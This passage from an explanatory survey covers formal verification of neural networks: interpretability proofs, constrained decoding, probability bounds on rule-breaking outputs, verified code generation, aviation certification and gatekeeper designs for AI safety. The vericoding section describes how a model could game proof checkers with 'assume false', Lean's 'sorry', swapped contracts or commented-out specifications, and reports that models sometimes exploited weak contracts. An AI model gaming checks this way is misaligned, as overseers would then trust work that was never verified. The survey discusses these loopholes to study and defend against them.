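These results support the view that when a specification is missing, the reason is the task and not the transformer. "The largest number" can be defined without referring to the network. Gross and colleagues say their form of theorem can capture "any aspect of model performance for which we have a formal specification". The results don't show that such proofs will work for large models. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case errors multiplied until the bound was useless, although the actual errors were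 small.

Later work has extended the method to other tasks, with modest gains. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

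*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applies the idea to a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. The paper outlines how to build a proof automatically from a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable features. It obtains meaningful bounds for parts of single layers but none for the whole model. The property to be proved is a low loss on the training stories. A perfect proof would show that the model predicts the next word of those stories well, which anyone can establish by running the model on them, but not that the model's own stories are any good.

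Full understanding is difficult even for far smaller networks. *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to explain networks mathematically. One family's task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a 10-parameter network that takes a list of two numbers, ARC derived the error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights alone.

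A version with 432 parameters that takes ten numbers as input is right 95.3% of the time, so a counterexample is easy to find. It is hard to work out from the weights how often the network fails. ARC identified what several of the units do, including one that approximately tracks the largest number so far, but could not produce an estimate as accurate as random testing gives with the same amount of computation. An estimate is a weaker goal than a proof, but Hilton (2026), in the August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, still calls this kind of target surprisingly difficult.

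### The case that a specification will come

ARC's research plan makes the strongest assumption about specifying generation. It includes a mathematically well-defined function that scores how good a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, are. ARC allows this function to be slow and impractical, which makes the requirement easier to meet, because the function only has to define the right answer, as the slow simulator does for a surrogate. ARC's estimation methods would then have to predict how often a model's outputs score badly without evaluating the function on each one.

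A second reason for optimism is that language models can help people write specifications, as they did for Elboher and colleagues. The same approach could turn "a limerick about a cat, with no violence" into a rhyme scheme, a syllable pattern and a list of banned words. It would help most with the parts of a request that already have a formal equivalent. "Funny" has none, so the specification would have to rely on another learned model to judge it.

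Judges may also improve until people trust them as much as they trust human critics, and a proof relative to such a judge would be very useful. A stronger judge wrongly credited fewer criteria in experiments, which suggests this could happen. But in the same experiments, a stronger judge didn't make up for a rubric that left out important things.

A written standard for good stories may still be possible. The second premise describes only what people have written so far, and it would become false if someone wrote the kind of function ARC wants. Verifying a generator against that function would be the same type of problem as verifying the 432-parameter network, but with billions of parameters and a far more complicated definition of the right answer.

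## What can still be proved about generators and their outputs

Nobody can prove that a model writes good stories without a precise definition of a good story. Other properties of generated text can be defined precisely enough for a program to check, such as whether an answer contains any email address from a fixed list. Such a property can be guaranteed for the network, for the network together with its decoding procedure, or for one finished output.

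The decoding procedure is ordinary code that uses the network's probabilities to pick each token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities. A finished output is a fixed text, which a program can check regardless of its source.

Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, measured how much decoding matters for a small model that plans how to manufacture a part. With greedy decoding, a version trained on 15% of the data got every test part right. The same version put more than 9% of its probability on plans that greedy decoding never picks. Some of those plans may be fine, since there is usually more than one way to make a part. In versions trained on very little data, however, the most probable of these plans violated the usual order of shaping,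 cutting and finishing. The perfect score therefore applies to the network with greedy decoding, and anyone who switches to sampling can't rely on it.

### Allowing only valid tokens

Grammar-constrained decoding guarantees the form of an output. Before each choice, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text. The decoder sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

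q(v) = p(v) / Z if token v is allowed, and 0 otherwise

Here p(v) is the network's probability for v, and Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens.

Suppose the output must be an object in JSON, a common format for exchanging data. One such object is {"age":34}. If we ignore spaces and treat each digit and punctuation mark as one token, the decoder works like this:

1. It allows only "{" as the first token, whatever the network prefers.
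2. It then allows only a quotation mark, which starts a key, or "}", which closes an empty object. If the network gives the quotation mark 50%, "}" 10% and everything else 40%, the decoder picks the quotation mark with probability 0.5/0.6, or 83%.
3. After the key and its closing quotation mark, it allows only a colon.
4. After the colon, it allows any value. A comma may then introduce another key, or "}" may close the object.
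5. After the final "}", it allows only the token that ends the text.

The second step follows an example in *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025). Each step leaves text that can still become valid JSON, so any finished output is valid JSON. This guarantee comes entirely from the decoder and would hold even if the network's weights were random, so it proves nothing about the network. Enforcing it also takes very little time, since the software described in *XGrammar* (2024) finds the allowed tokens for JSON in under 40 microseconds per token.

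The guarantee doesn't cover content, since {"age":340} is also valid JSON. A schema, which lists the required keys and the permitted values, can restrict the age to between 0 and 120 but can't ensure that it's correct. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compares grammars on 100 requests that each come with a schema and a correct answer. Every model did better with a general JSON grammar than with none, and better still with one made from the specific schema. But the script that turns schemas into grammars failed on some of them, so this stronger guarantee isn't available for every schema.

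The decoder also can't guarantee that the output will be complete. If the system stops after six tokens, it may return `{"age":3`, which isn't valid JSON. The decoder could prevent this by counting tokens and ruling out any that leave too little room to finish. But with a limit of seven tokens, it would have to close the object after the first digit, so an age of 34 would be output as 3.

Removing tokens can even change the answer. Suppose a form accepts only "yes" or "no", but the network would probably have written "not sure", as the two tokens "no" and "t sure". It gives "no" a 90% probability as the first token and "yes" 10%. It would stop after "no" 1% of the time and after "yes" 90% of the time, so without the constraint it answers "yes" 9% of the time and "no" 0.9% of the time. The constrained decoder accepts "no" as the first token and then forces the answer to end, so it returns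 "no" 90% of the time.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes the goal as an output that always has the required structure and is still useful. Since a decoder usually has no way to compute usefulness, most methods are designed to stay close to the network's probabilities instead. The schema also influences the content. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that the network reads each key before it writes the value. Renaming a key can therefore change the value, even if the permitted values stay the same.

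### Bounds on how often a model breaks a rule

Language models normally give every token a probability above zero, so plain sampling can produce any short text. A claim that the model will never print a certain email address is therefore false, and it is more useful to ask how likely the model is to print it.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on this probability for any rule that a program can check by reading the response. The verifier takes one prompt and builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one.

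In their small example, a user asks for a command that lists all files in a directory, including hidden ones. The rule forbids any response that contains "rm", which deletes files, "chmod", which changes who may use them, or the name of a file of user accounts. After eight calls to the network, the verifier has this result:

| Response | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ls -la | 0.30 | Allowed |
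| ls | 0.18 | Allowed |
| echo ~ | 0.10 | Allowed |
| rm -rf /home | 0.09 | Forbidden |
| Everything else | 0.33 | Unresolved |

The probability of an allowed response is at least 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.58. It is at most 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, because all the unresolved responses might be allowed. More calls would narrow the interval. The method is a form of branch-and-bound that splits the possible outputs instead of the inputs.

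An allowed response isn't necessarily helpful. "ls" leaves out hidden files, and "echo ~" prints only the path to the user's home directory, but neither breaks the rule.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three rules. The first forbids responses that contain any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron company's archive, the second forbids code that matches a list of insecure patterns in C and C++, and the third forbids text that a network called Detoxify scores as toxic. For each rule, they used 300 prompts that combine a request with instructions designed to provoke a violation. The table gives average bounds on the probability that a response obeys the rule. For code, it gives the number of prompts that the verifier proved risky, meaning that this probability is below 90%, and the number it proved safe.

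| Model | No leaked address | No toxic text | Code prompts: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.513–0.517 | 0.684–0.908 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.527–0.536 | 0.031–0.317 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.470–0.513 | 0.004–0.394 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.466–0.486 | 0.566–0.786 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.510–0.523 | 0.022–0.237 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

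The bounds for email addresses are tight because the responses are short and a few of them account for most of the probability. For toxicity, the average gap between the bounds is more than 20 percentage points, and for code, the verifier left 40% to 54% of prompts undecided.

The largest of these models has about 500 times as many parameters as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. The method can handle it because it only runs the network on particular texts and never analyses the weights, so a larger network makes each call slower but doesn't make the mathematics harder. However, each proof covers a single prompt, while a robustness proof covers infinitely many inputs. Each proof also covers only short responses, of at most 16 tokens for addresses and 32 for the other rules, because the number of possible texts grows quickly with length. The proofs assume plain sampling,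 so a different decoding procedure needs a new proof.

Proving a prompt safe is harder than proving it risky. To prove risk, the verifier needs to find forbidden responses with a total probability above 10%, but to prove safety it needs to find allowed responses with a total of at least 90%. A refusal can be worded in many ways, and each may be very improbable. In one test of a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, the reasoning ended 301 times in a decision to refuse a toxic request. The verifier proved the answer that followed safe in only one of these cases, proved it risky in nine, and left the rest undecided.

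Spieker and colleagues use the same accounting for manufacturing plans, counting unexplored plans first as failures and then as successes. Their domain is much easier to cover because the model's inputs describe only 7,840 possible parts. An earlier method, in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), considers only a few of the most probable tokens at each step, so its results apply to a decoder with the same restriction.

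Detoxify is itself a learned judge, so a proof about its score inherits every mistake in it.

### What a clean sample shows

Statistical certificates need even less access to the model. If someone draws 300 prompts independently, runs the model on each, and finds no failures, the failure rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. This is because a model with a 1% failure rate would get through all 300 prompts without a failure only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

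The certificate doesn't require a written rule, because people can judge the outputs. If an editor reads 300 stories and would publish all of them, the editor would probably reject at most about 1% of further stories from the same source. This is one of the few rigorous statements about quality, although it concerns one editor's judgement. Rare failures require many more trials, because a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

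The bound covers only the average failure rate over the distribution the prompts were drawn from, so a model that fails on every Welsh prompt can still pass if such prompts are rare. It gives no protection against an attacker who searches for a prompt that works instead of drawing one at random. The bound is also no longer valid if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes on the same 300 prompts.

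Wadhwa and colleagues combine sampling with proof by running their verifier on randomly drawn prompts. They drew 300 prompts from a collection of 5,000 and proved Gemma-3-12B risky on 281 of them. With 95% confidence, the model is therefore risky on at least 90% of the collection. Those prompts all try to provoke toxic text, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary use.

A sample with no failures also can't show that a failure is possible. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for rare failures by following responses whose internal activations resemble those of known harmful responses. This guidance may be wrong, but the total probability of the harmful responses they find is still a sound lower bound on the true probability of harm.

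In one study, researchers asked Microsoft's Phi-4 for the ingredients of an explosive and counted a response as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, random sampling found no harmful response and gave an upper bound of 26% on the probability of one. The study's search method gave a lower bound of about 2 × 10^−14. These bounds differ by a factor of about ten trillion, so they reveal very little about how often the model fails. The search is more useful for finding examples of harmful responses, which developers can use in further training. A person still has to check these examples, because a refusal that mentioned one of the chemicals would also count as harmful.

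Wadhwa and colleagues note that a lower bound on harm can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. They also report that, with the same budget, their version of this method proved fewer prompts risky than their verifier did.

### Checking a finished program or proof

A single output is often the easiest thing to guarantee. If a model writes a program and a proof that the program meets a formal contract, a checker can accept or reject the result without analyzing the network. Similarly, the certificate checker for physical simulations works whether a network or a conventional solver supplied the fields.

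Suppose the contract is for a function that finds the largest number in a non-empty list. It requires that the result be in the list and that no number in the list be larger. The model writes a loop that keeps the largest number seen so far in a variable m. It adds the statement "m is the largest of the first i numbers" as a loop invariant, meaning that it should stay true on every pass. The checker must prove that the invariant is true at the start, that each pass keeps it true, and that it implies the contract once i reaches the end of the list. If the model had started with m = 0, the program would return 0 for the list −3, −5. The proof would fail at the first step, because 0 isn't in the list.

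Benchmarks mostly use three systems. Dafny is a programming language whose verifier searches for proofs automatically, helped by hints such as loop invariants. Verus does the same for Rust programs. In Lean, the author supplies the proof, and a small core program checks every step.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models formal contracts and asked for programs with proofs. Each model had five attempts on most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

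| System | Tasks | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

These results are from September 2025, when the best models tested were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so they probably understate what newer models can do. Most of the solutions were also under 100 lines.

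Success rates are higher when the program already exists and the model only has to add the missing hints. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 such tasks, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for a single model in 2025, and about 96% of the tasks were solved by at least one model. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes this as progress in localised proof repair, which is narrower than writing verified programs from scratch.

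A low success rate makes generation slower but not less safe, because the checker rejects the failures and the user never has to run a faulty program. If a model succeeds on 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time.

This works only if the model can't tamper with the check. Dafny and Verus accept the statement "assume false", which makes anything provable, and Lean has a placeholder called "sorry" that stands in for a missing proof. A model could also replace the contract with one that is always true. Bursuc and colleagues therefore prevented the models from changing the contracts and rejected any solution that used a known bypass. They also guarded against a model opening a comment in one part of a file and closing it in another, which would have commented out the contract in between, but no model tried this.

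Mathematics is especially well suited to output checking because a precisely stated theorem fully specifies what its proof must establish, and any valid proof is acceptable. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that many of the proofs have Lean versions and that more will follow.

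OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version could contain errors. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians have not confirmed the major claims, and that such reviews usually take months or years. The same model wrote all the manuscripts, but readers have much better reason to believe those that Lean has accepted. Lean doesn't check whether a paper is readable or cites the right earlier work, and OpenAI says it still needs to improve both.

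### When the contract is wrong

Output checking can accept a wrong program if the formal statement doesn't match what its author meant. For example, if the contract for finding the largest number in a list omits the condition that the result must be in the list, a program can satisfy it by always returning the largest number the computer can store.

For each language and task source, Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen solutions that the checker had accepted. About 9% of the contracts were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. So in roughly a quarter of these cases, the checker had correctly accepted a solution to a different problem from the one intended. When a contract was weak, the models sometimes satisfied it with a trivial solution.

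That quarter isn't a general error rate for translation from ordinary language. Some contracts came from English descriptions, but others came from another formal language, such as Dafny, and language models did much of the translating. The sample was also small and included only solved tasks, where weak contracts are probably overrepresented because they are easier to meet.

*AxDafny* (2026), which presents a system for writing verified Dafny programs, warns that contracts can create misplaced confidence if they are incomplete, incorrect or misaligned with what the user wants. Output checking still requires human judgement, but it reduces how much a person has to read. The contract for the largest number has two conditions, however long the program and its proof are. Similarly, a mathematician relying on a Lean proof has to read the theorem and its definitions, but can skip the argument.

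Ordinary tests can also expose a bad contract. Some tasks come with tests, which Bursuc and colleagues hide from the model and run on the finished program. The *AxDafny* benchmark translates each verified program into Python and runs it against a programming competition's tests under a time limit. A program can pass the verifier and still exceed the time limit, because its contract doesn't cover speed.

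## Which networks aviation regulators and AI safety researchers propose to verify

An aircraft manufacturer can use a proof about a network only if the authority that certifies the aircraft accepts it as evidence. In Europe that authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In April 2023, EASA published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a study with the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace on what formal methods could contribute.

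### Predicting when a bearing will fail

ForMuLA's test case was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, and nothing in flight depends on it directly. According to EASA, the study gave concrete evidence that formal methods, together with statistical techniques, can help check such a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour.

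According to EASA's announcement, the study grew out of two objectives in the agency's guidance. The first is the stability of the trained model, which is close to local robustness. The second is the stability of the learning algorithm, meaning that slightly different training data should not produce a very different network. A verifier that analyses one finished network can establish the first but not the second.

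Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, describe how to verify a network that estimates how long bearings will last, which they trained on records of bearings wearing out. They formalised stability and monotonicity. Their monotonicity property concerns the sequence of values a condition indicator takes over time. If the indicator is vibration, for example, one would not expect a steeper rise to lengthen the bearing's estimated life.

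Engineers can write such properties without knowing the true remaining life of any bearing. But as with the Airbus stress surrogate, proving them doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

Kirov and colleagues wanted the properties to hold everywhere, but they checked them only around the points of a test set, by combining bound propagation with a search for counterexamples. They left for future work the question of how well these local checks approximate the global property.

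According to Collins Aerospace (2023), one of the project's goals was to propose formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance", a method the regulator expects to accept for meeting an objective. In the published conclusion, however, EASA states that the report recommends no particular method or tool, that the tools need further development before they suit machine-learning applications, and that networks with many inputs need more research.

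### What the regulators ask for

Existing aviation standards assume that engineers write requirements and can trace each piece of code back to one, but the parts of a trained network can't be traced this way. Code coverage, the share of the code that tests exercise, is a standard measure of how thorough testing is, but it is not meaningful for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

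EASA's replacement rules were still proposals in September 2026. In November 2025, the agency responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It intends them to cover the areas of aviation named in the Act and to be extendable to others later. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments had closed in March, the agency's responses were pending and a second proposal would follow. EASA's more technical guidance is in a series of concept papers. In June 2026, it opened a ten-week consultation on the third issue, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems.

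In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions for regulators to ask developers. They include what task the system supports, which decisions it may influence, where its operational domain ends, and what it should not be used for. Developers should also explain whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how they verified the model's performance, generalisation and robustness.

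A verifier needs answers to most of the same questions, since the intended function should supply the property and the operational domain should supply the inputs. But a regulator can accept answers in ordinary prose, and none of the questions requires a proof. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA asks in its guidance for measurable bounds on how well a network will perform on new data, which developers typically support with a mix of tests and theory. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal methods among the emerging techniques being explored.

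The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The standard is behind schedule. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, gave June 2026 as the target, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's annual report (2026), published that month, still listed ED-324 as under development, and its working group page now gives 31 December 2026 as the target.

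The first issue covers only networks that learn from examples with known answers and stop learning before they enter service. Aviation grades components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety, and the draft excludes levels A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee could not agree on guidance for those two levels, and that EASA will also exclude them at first.

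Regulators sort networks mainly by how much harm a failure could do, not by how well they can be specified. If a collision-avoidance network ranked as A or B, the draft standard would not apply to it, even if its developers had compared it with its table at every grid point. A network that suggests routes to a dispatcher might qualify with a much vaguer specification. This is reasonable as a first step, because mistakes in less critical functions do little harm while regulators gain experience, but the networks with the strongest available proofs may have to wait.

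One early American case meets both criteria. Collins built a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The network is a surrogate, so engineers can compare its advice with the original algorithm's. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, a failure would have minor consequences, and the function ranks as D. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, agreed with Collins on how to show that the network complies with the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the submission that opened this process covered the network's design, operating domain, training data and test results, but they don't mention a formal proof.

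The FAA thinks the draft standard concentrates on how developers build a network and gives too little attention to evaluating the network they deploy. The FAA's own list of characteristics to evaluate includes sensitivity (how much the output changes when the input changes) and expected error. A verifier can bound sensitivity over a whole region of inputs. Expected error is a statistical average, so it also depends on how often each input occurs, which a robustness proof doesn't establish.

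EASA's conference paper discusses AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work, such as software that helps prepare safety evidence. EASA says such a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. By that reasoning, a company could use an unverified language model to write a proof, provided a trusted checker accepts the proof and a person has read the theorem.

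### Writing the domain down

EASA requires developers to define an operating domain but doesn't prescribe a method. Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose one in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). They adapt a table format from the car industry and apply it to PYCASX, which gives pilots advice from both Horizontal and Vertical CAS. PYCASX pairs its networks with lists of exceptions so that together they reproduce the original lookup tables exactly.

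The method starts with a plain description of who will use the system and how. From this, the developers write a domain for the whole system, decide which functions a network will perform, and derive a more detailed domain for each network. The system's domain has about 40 rows, including these:

| Condition | Included or excluded | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Included | 10,000 to 66,000 feet |
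| Airspeed of each aircraft | Included | 0 to 600 knots |
| Vertical rate of each aircraft | Included | Up to 5,000 feet per minute, up or down |
| Horizontal acceleration of each aircraft | Included | Up to 1.5 g either way |
| Turn rate the pilot's aircraft can reach | Included | At least 3 degrees per second |
| How the intruder reports its position | Included | ADS-B, a radio broadcast |
| Adverse weather | Excluded | Any |
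| Buildings and other structures | Excluded | Any |

If a condition isn't in the table, the developers are assuming that it doesn't affect the system, and they have to validate that assumption.

The next step is to translate these conditions into a network's numerical inputs, where the embedding gap appears again. Vertical CAS uses the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, not the altitude of either one. Werner and colleagues therefore calculate the largest relevant difference from the maximum vertical rate and the maximum time until the aircraft are closest. For example, if each aircraft can climb or descend at 5,000 feet per minute, in 40 seconds they can close a gap of at most 10,000 × 40/60, or about 6,700 feet.

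The definition of each network's domain also includes how often different values occur and, where possible, which sensor measures them. Statistical claims about a network depend on this information, but a proof that covers every input in the domain needs only the ranges of values.

Precise ranges make mistakes easier to find. At 600 knots, turning at 3 degrees per second requires a sideways acceleration of about 1.65 g, above the table's limit of 1.5 g. If that limit applies to turns as well as to changes of speed, an aircraft can't follow the strongest turn advisory at the top of the speed range without leaving the domain. Fixing this would require raising the limit or lowering the maximum speed to about 545 knots.

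The table also includes situations that no aeroplane could be in. Under the format's rules, a system must work for every combination of the included values, and one combination is an aeroplane standing still at 66,000 feet. A verifier could report a counterexample there that has no practical meaning. Excluding that combination would take a condition that links speed to altitude, which separate rows can't express.

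The choice of speed range can determine whether the verified domain includes a known failure. A maximum of 600 knots, about 1,013 feet per second, would exclude the near-collision that Bak and Tran found in their ACAS Xu networks with an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second, but not the one with an intruder at 390 feet per second. A manufacturer could remove the first failure from its evidence by lowering the maximum speed, which is legitimate only if intruders that fast can't appear in that airspace.

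Other rows of the table are not precise enough for a verifier. The table doesn't define "adverse" weather, and the networks receive no information about weather, so a person or another instrument has to notice such weather and switch the system off. Werner and colleagues leave experts to judge whether the domain is correct and complete. They also say that their method meets only some of EASA's objectives and can't support certification alone.

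A domain states where a network must work but not what it must do there. PYCASX already has its tables for that.

### Guaranteed safe AI

General-purpose AI systems have no table of correct outputs or short list of operating conditions. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) nevertheless propose mathematical guarantees for them in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their co-authors include Sanjit Seshia, who has written much of the literature on specifying learned systems, and Clark Barrett, who co-developed Reluplex.

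Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a probability:

P(unacceptable effect in world model W) ≤ ε for every W under consideration

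The closed-loop proof for Horizontal CAS already has this structure. Its world model is the set of equations for how two aircraft move, its safety specification is the minimum separation between them, and its verifier is the program that traces every reachable situation. A general-purpose system would need a world model and a specification that each cover far more.

The first difficulty is defining harm. For a rule that an AI must not help anyone make a dangerous virus, someone would have to define "dangerous" for genetic sequences that nobody has studied, and "help" for an answer that is harmless alone but useful in combination with ten others. A list of forbidden sequences is precise, but an AI could comply with it and still describe a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

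A world model is also hard to write for a chatbot. An aircraft's next position can be calculated from its speed and direction, but no known equations predict the effect of a chatbot's answer, which depends on who reads it and what they do next.

Even a detailed world model may be wrong. Andrew Dickson emphasises in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety that a proof applies to a model of the world, not to the world itself. Julian and Kochenderfer's model contained only two aircraft and a few equations, yet they lost their guarantee for the original Horizontal CAS networks when they let the turn rates vary slightly.

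A partial answer is to use world models that set limits on what can happen instead of predicting what will. The proof about the car in a crosswind, for example, assumed only a limit on how fast the wind could change. Engineers can then measure whether real winds stay within that limit. This works for wind and sensor errors, but nobody has a comparable limit on what people may do with a piece of advice.

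A probabilistic guarantee can also include doubt about the model itself. Let δ be the probability that reality matches none of the world models under consideration. Then:

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

Suppose a proof gives an ε of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance (δ) that every model omits something important. The total bound is then just over 1%. Reducing ε to one in a billion would barely change it, so the effort should go into testing the models. δ has to come from experiments or expert judgement, because no proof can supply it.

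Supporters of the approach can also restrict the AI's task. For example, an AI that schedules power stations has measurable effects and written limits on voltage and load. The proof covers only that job and no longer holds if someone gives the AI access to email.

### A checker between the AI and the world

A small, verified program, sometimes called a gatekeeper, can check each action the AI proposes and replace any that could be unsafe, so the AI itself may not need verification.

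For example, a vehicle must stay within 1 metre of a centre line. At each step it can move up to 0.5 metres, and a gust may then push it 0.3 metres. The gatekeeper therefore accepts a move only if it ends within 0.7 metres of the line. If the vehicle is 0.6 metres from the line and the AI proposes moving 0.3 metres further out, the vehicle would end up at 0.9 metres, and a gust could push it to 1.2. The gatekeeper rejects that move and steers the vehicle back 0.5 metres instead, to 0.1 metres from the line. Because a safe move exists from every permitted position, the vehicle always stays within the 1-metre limit, whatever the AI proposes.

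As with grammar-constrained decoding, the guarantee comes entirely from the ordinary code around the network, and it doesn't make the AI useful.

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), took up this idea. It started in 2024 with £59 million and Dalrymple as its director. The initial plan was to use advanced AI to help build the world models and proofs for gatekeepers in particular industries. This would reduce the labour of writing them, but people would still have to decide whether the specification describes what they want, and AI-written contracts for programs have often failed to do so.

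A gatekeeper needs a safe alternative whenever it rejects an action. A factory robot can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't. Every action with consequences must also pass through the gatekeeper, so it provides no protection if the AI can reach the motors or the internet by another route. For a chatbot, the action is the text itself. Refusing to answer is often a safe alternative, but for most conversations nobody has written the rule a gatekeeper needs to decide which answers to refuse.

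Developers of general-purpose systems can instead make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases that rely on several kinds of evidence rather than one proof.
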